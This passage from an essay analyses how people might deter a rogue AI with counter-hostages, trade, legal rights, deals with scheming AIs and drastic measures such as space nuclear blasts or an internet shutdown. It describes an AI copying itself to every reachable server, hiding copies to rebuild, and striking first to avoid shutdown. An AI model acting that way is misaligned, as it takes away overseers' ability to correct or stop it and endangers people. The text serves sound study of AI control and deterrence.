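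To solve this problem, Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might then give an AI computing power in exchange for the cure to a deadly cancer. No court could enforce a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, because the destroyed side could not sue. But billions of small deals could make peace worth more to both sides than victory. Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be switched off would not work reliably, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable.

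The size of the gain from trade matters a good deal. Suppose trade adds 2,500 to what each side gets from peace, making it 5,500. Attacking a peaceful partner brings only 5,000, so it is no longer worthwhile. But an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, so it will stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance that humans will stay peaceful too is more than two thirds. If trade adds 5,000 instead, a chance of just over one in four is enough. Trade makes peace possible in this example, but an AI that is suspicious enough would still attack.

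A promised benefit can also become a counter-hostage. Salib and Goldstein point out that a court can take nothing from an AI with no rights, but an AI that has earned wealth and can use it for its own purposes has a reason to fear a fine. In terms of the five conditions, people would have created something that the AI values, that is within their reach, and that they have an established habit of sparing.

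The rights people grant AIs affect what people can hold at risk. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making an AI the legal owner of its compute and its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), with ownership as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It argues that such AIs would value the law for protecting them from each other as well as from people, and so would stop any one of them from seizing power. But governments that honoured these rights could no longer use the compute and weights as a counter-hostage, and they have no better one. If the AIs then colluded instead of checking one another, people would have little left to threaten them with.

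The main problem with making any of these offers to an AI that already has weapons is that they come too late. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, suggest paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. They expect such deals to appeal to AIs that scheme against people but have little chance of taking over, while an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse. Paying an AI that has already made a threat would also be paying a ransom, and the AI would learn that threats work. People would have to make their offers earlier, to weaker systems that had not threatened anyone.

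The AI would also have to believe that people would keep their promises. The forum post *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends choosing deals that people can complete and the AI can verify in the near term, rather than trying to make distant promises more credible. A series of small payments made on time might then lead an AI to trust promises of larger ones, though it would also know that people had good reason to keep their word while the stakes were low.

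### Copies elsewhere

An AI might not care about losing one data centre if it had copies in others. As Vox notes, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres at once, and a rogue AI would probably copy itself to every server it could reach before anyone switched it off.

Copies of the AI weaken a counter-hostage but don't necessarily make it useless, because the hostage only has to be worth more to the AI than what people demand. An AI that kept a tenth of its compute would still have lost nine tenths, and it may prefer to make a modest concession. The copies would also need hardware. Vermeer thinks a rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing resources among scattered devices, while people could dedicate whole data centres to fighting it. This argument fails if the AI is patient, because a few hidden copies might be enough for one that was content to wait ten years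 and rebuild.

### An AI that strikes first

Pre-emption is a more serious worry. Stalin's army protected him only while it looked unlikely to attack, and an off-switch likewise protects people only while they look unlikely to use it. An AI that believes people are about to switch it off has nothing to gain by waiting. Salib and Goldstein think the AI could fear many more people than the company that owns it, since the police, the government and perhaps everyone else would take the company's side. The AI would then have a motive to disable all of them at once.

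People could reduce this danger by making shutdowns limited and predictable. An AI that expected a pause of a few days after a specific act would have less reason to panic than one that expected deletion at any moment. But people often have good reason to delete or retrain a misaligned AI even if it has threatened nobody, and promising to spare it would mean giving up that option. They should keep the option for weak systems, since they can use it safely. The promise becomes worth considering only for an AI that could fight back, and such an AI may already have watched people retrain all its predecessors.

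### Harm to people

Some ways of hurting an AI would hurt people more than they hurt the AI. Vermeer examined three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world.

One option was to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that would damage electronics on the ground. Affecting even a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions. The pulses could cripple power grids and communications, but the walls of large data centres could shield the computers inside. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

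Shutting down the internet would disrupt banks, public safety, traffic control, armed forces and the systems that run critical infrastructure. It would probably not work completely, and at best it would contain the AI. Vermeer also considered releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing resources. That would do less damage to infrastructure, but people might lose control of these programs too.

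He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that people should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. He also gives a useful test for the nuclear option: it must damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to respond. An AI with backups might recover sooner than a country without electricity.

An AI that understood this damage would have little reason to believe a threat to cause it. But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, as well as attempts to deter or persuade an AI. He thinks local measures would probably be better whenever people can identify the target. They would still do some harm, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the same data centres, but a government could carry them out without ruining its own country. That makes a threat to use them more useful than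 an apocalyptic threat that people wouldn't carry out.

### Is it wrong to threaten an AI?

An AI might have interests of its own, and some philosophers think AIs could soon be conscious or able to suffer. Threatening such an AI to control it could then be cruel. Nobody can settle the question yet, but Salib and Goldstein's model does not depend on it, because an AI that felt nothing could still act to protect its goals.

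Even if AIs have interests, threatening to pause one that has threatened to kill people looks much like self-defence. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* suggests that going offline temporarily may not harm an AI, even during the pause. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights could coexist with an off-switch, much as courts already balance one person's rights against another's. Deleting an AI, or threatening to make it suffer, would be much harder to defend, and neither would be necessary if the threat of a pause were enough to deter it.

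Cutting the power to a data centre might also stop other AIs that had threatened nobody, which is unfair to them if they have interests. Stalin's use of Western Europe as a counter-hostage was far worse, because an invasion would have killed a great many people who had not threatened him, whereas people could switch a paused AI back on.
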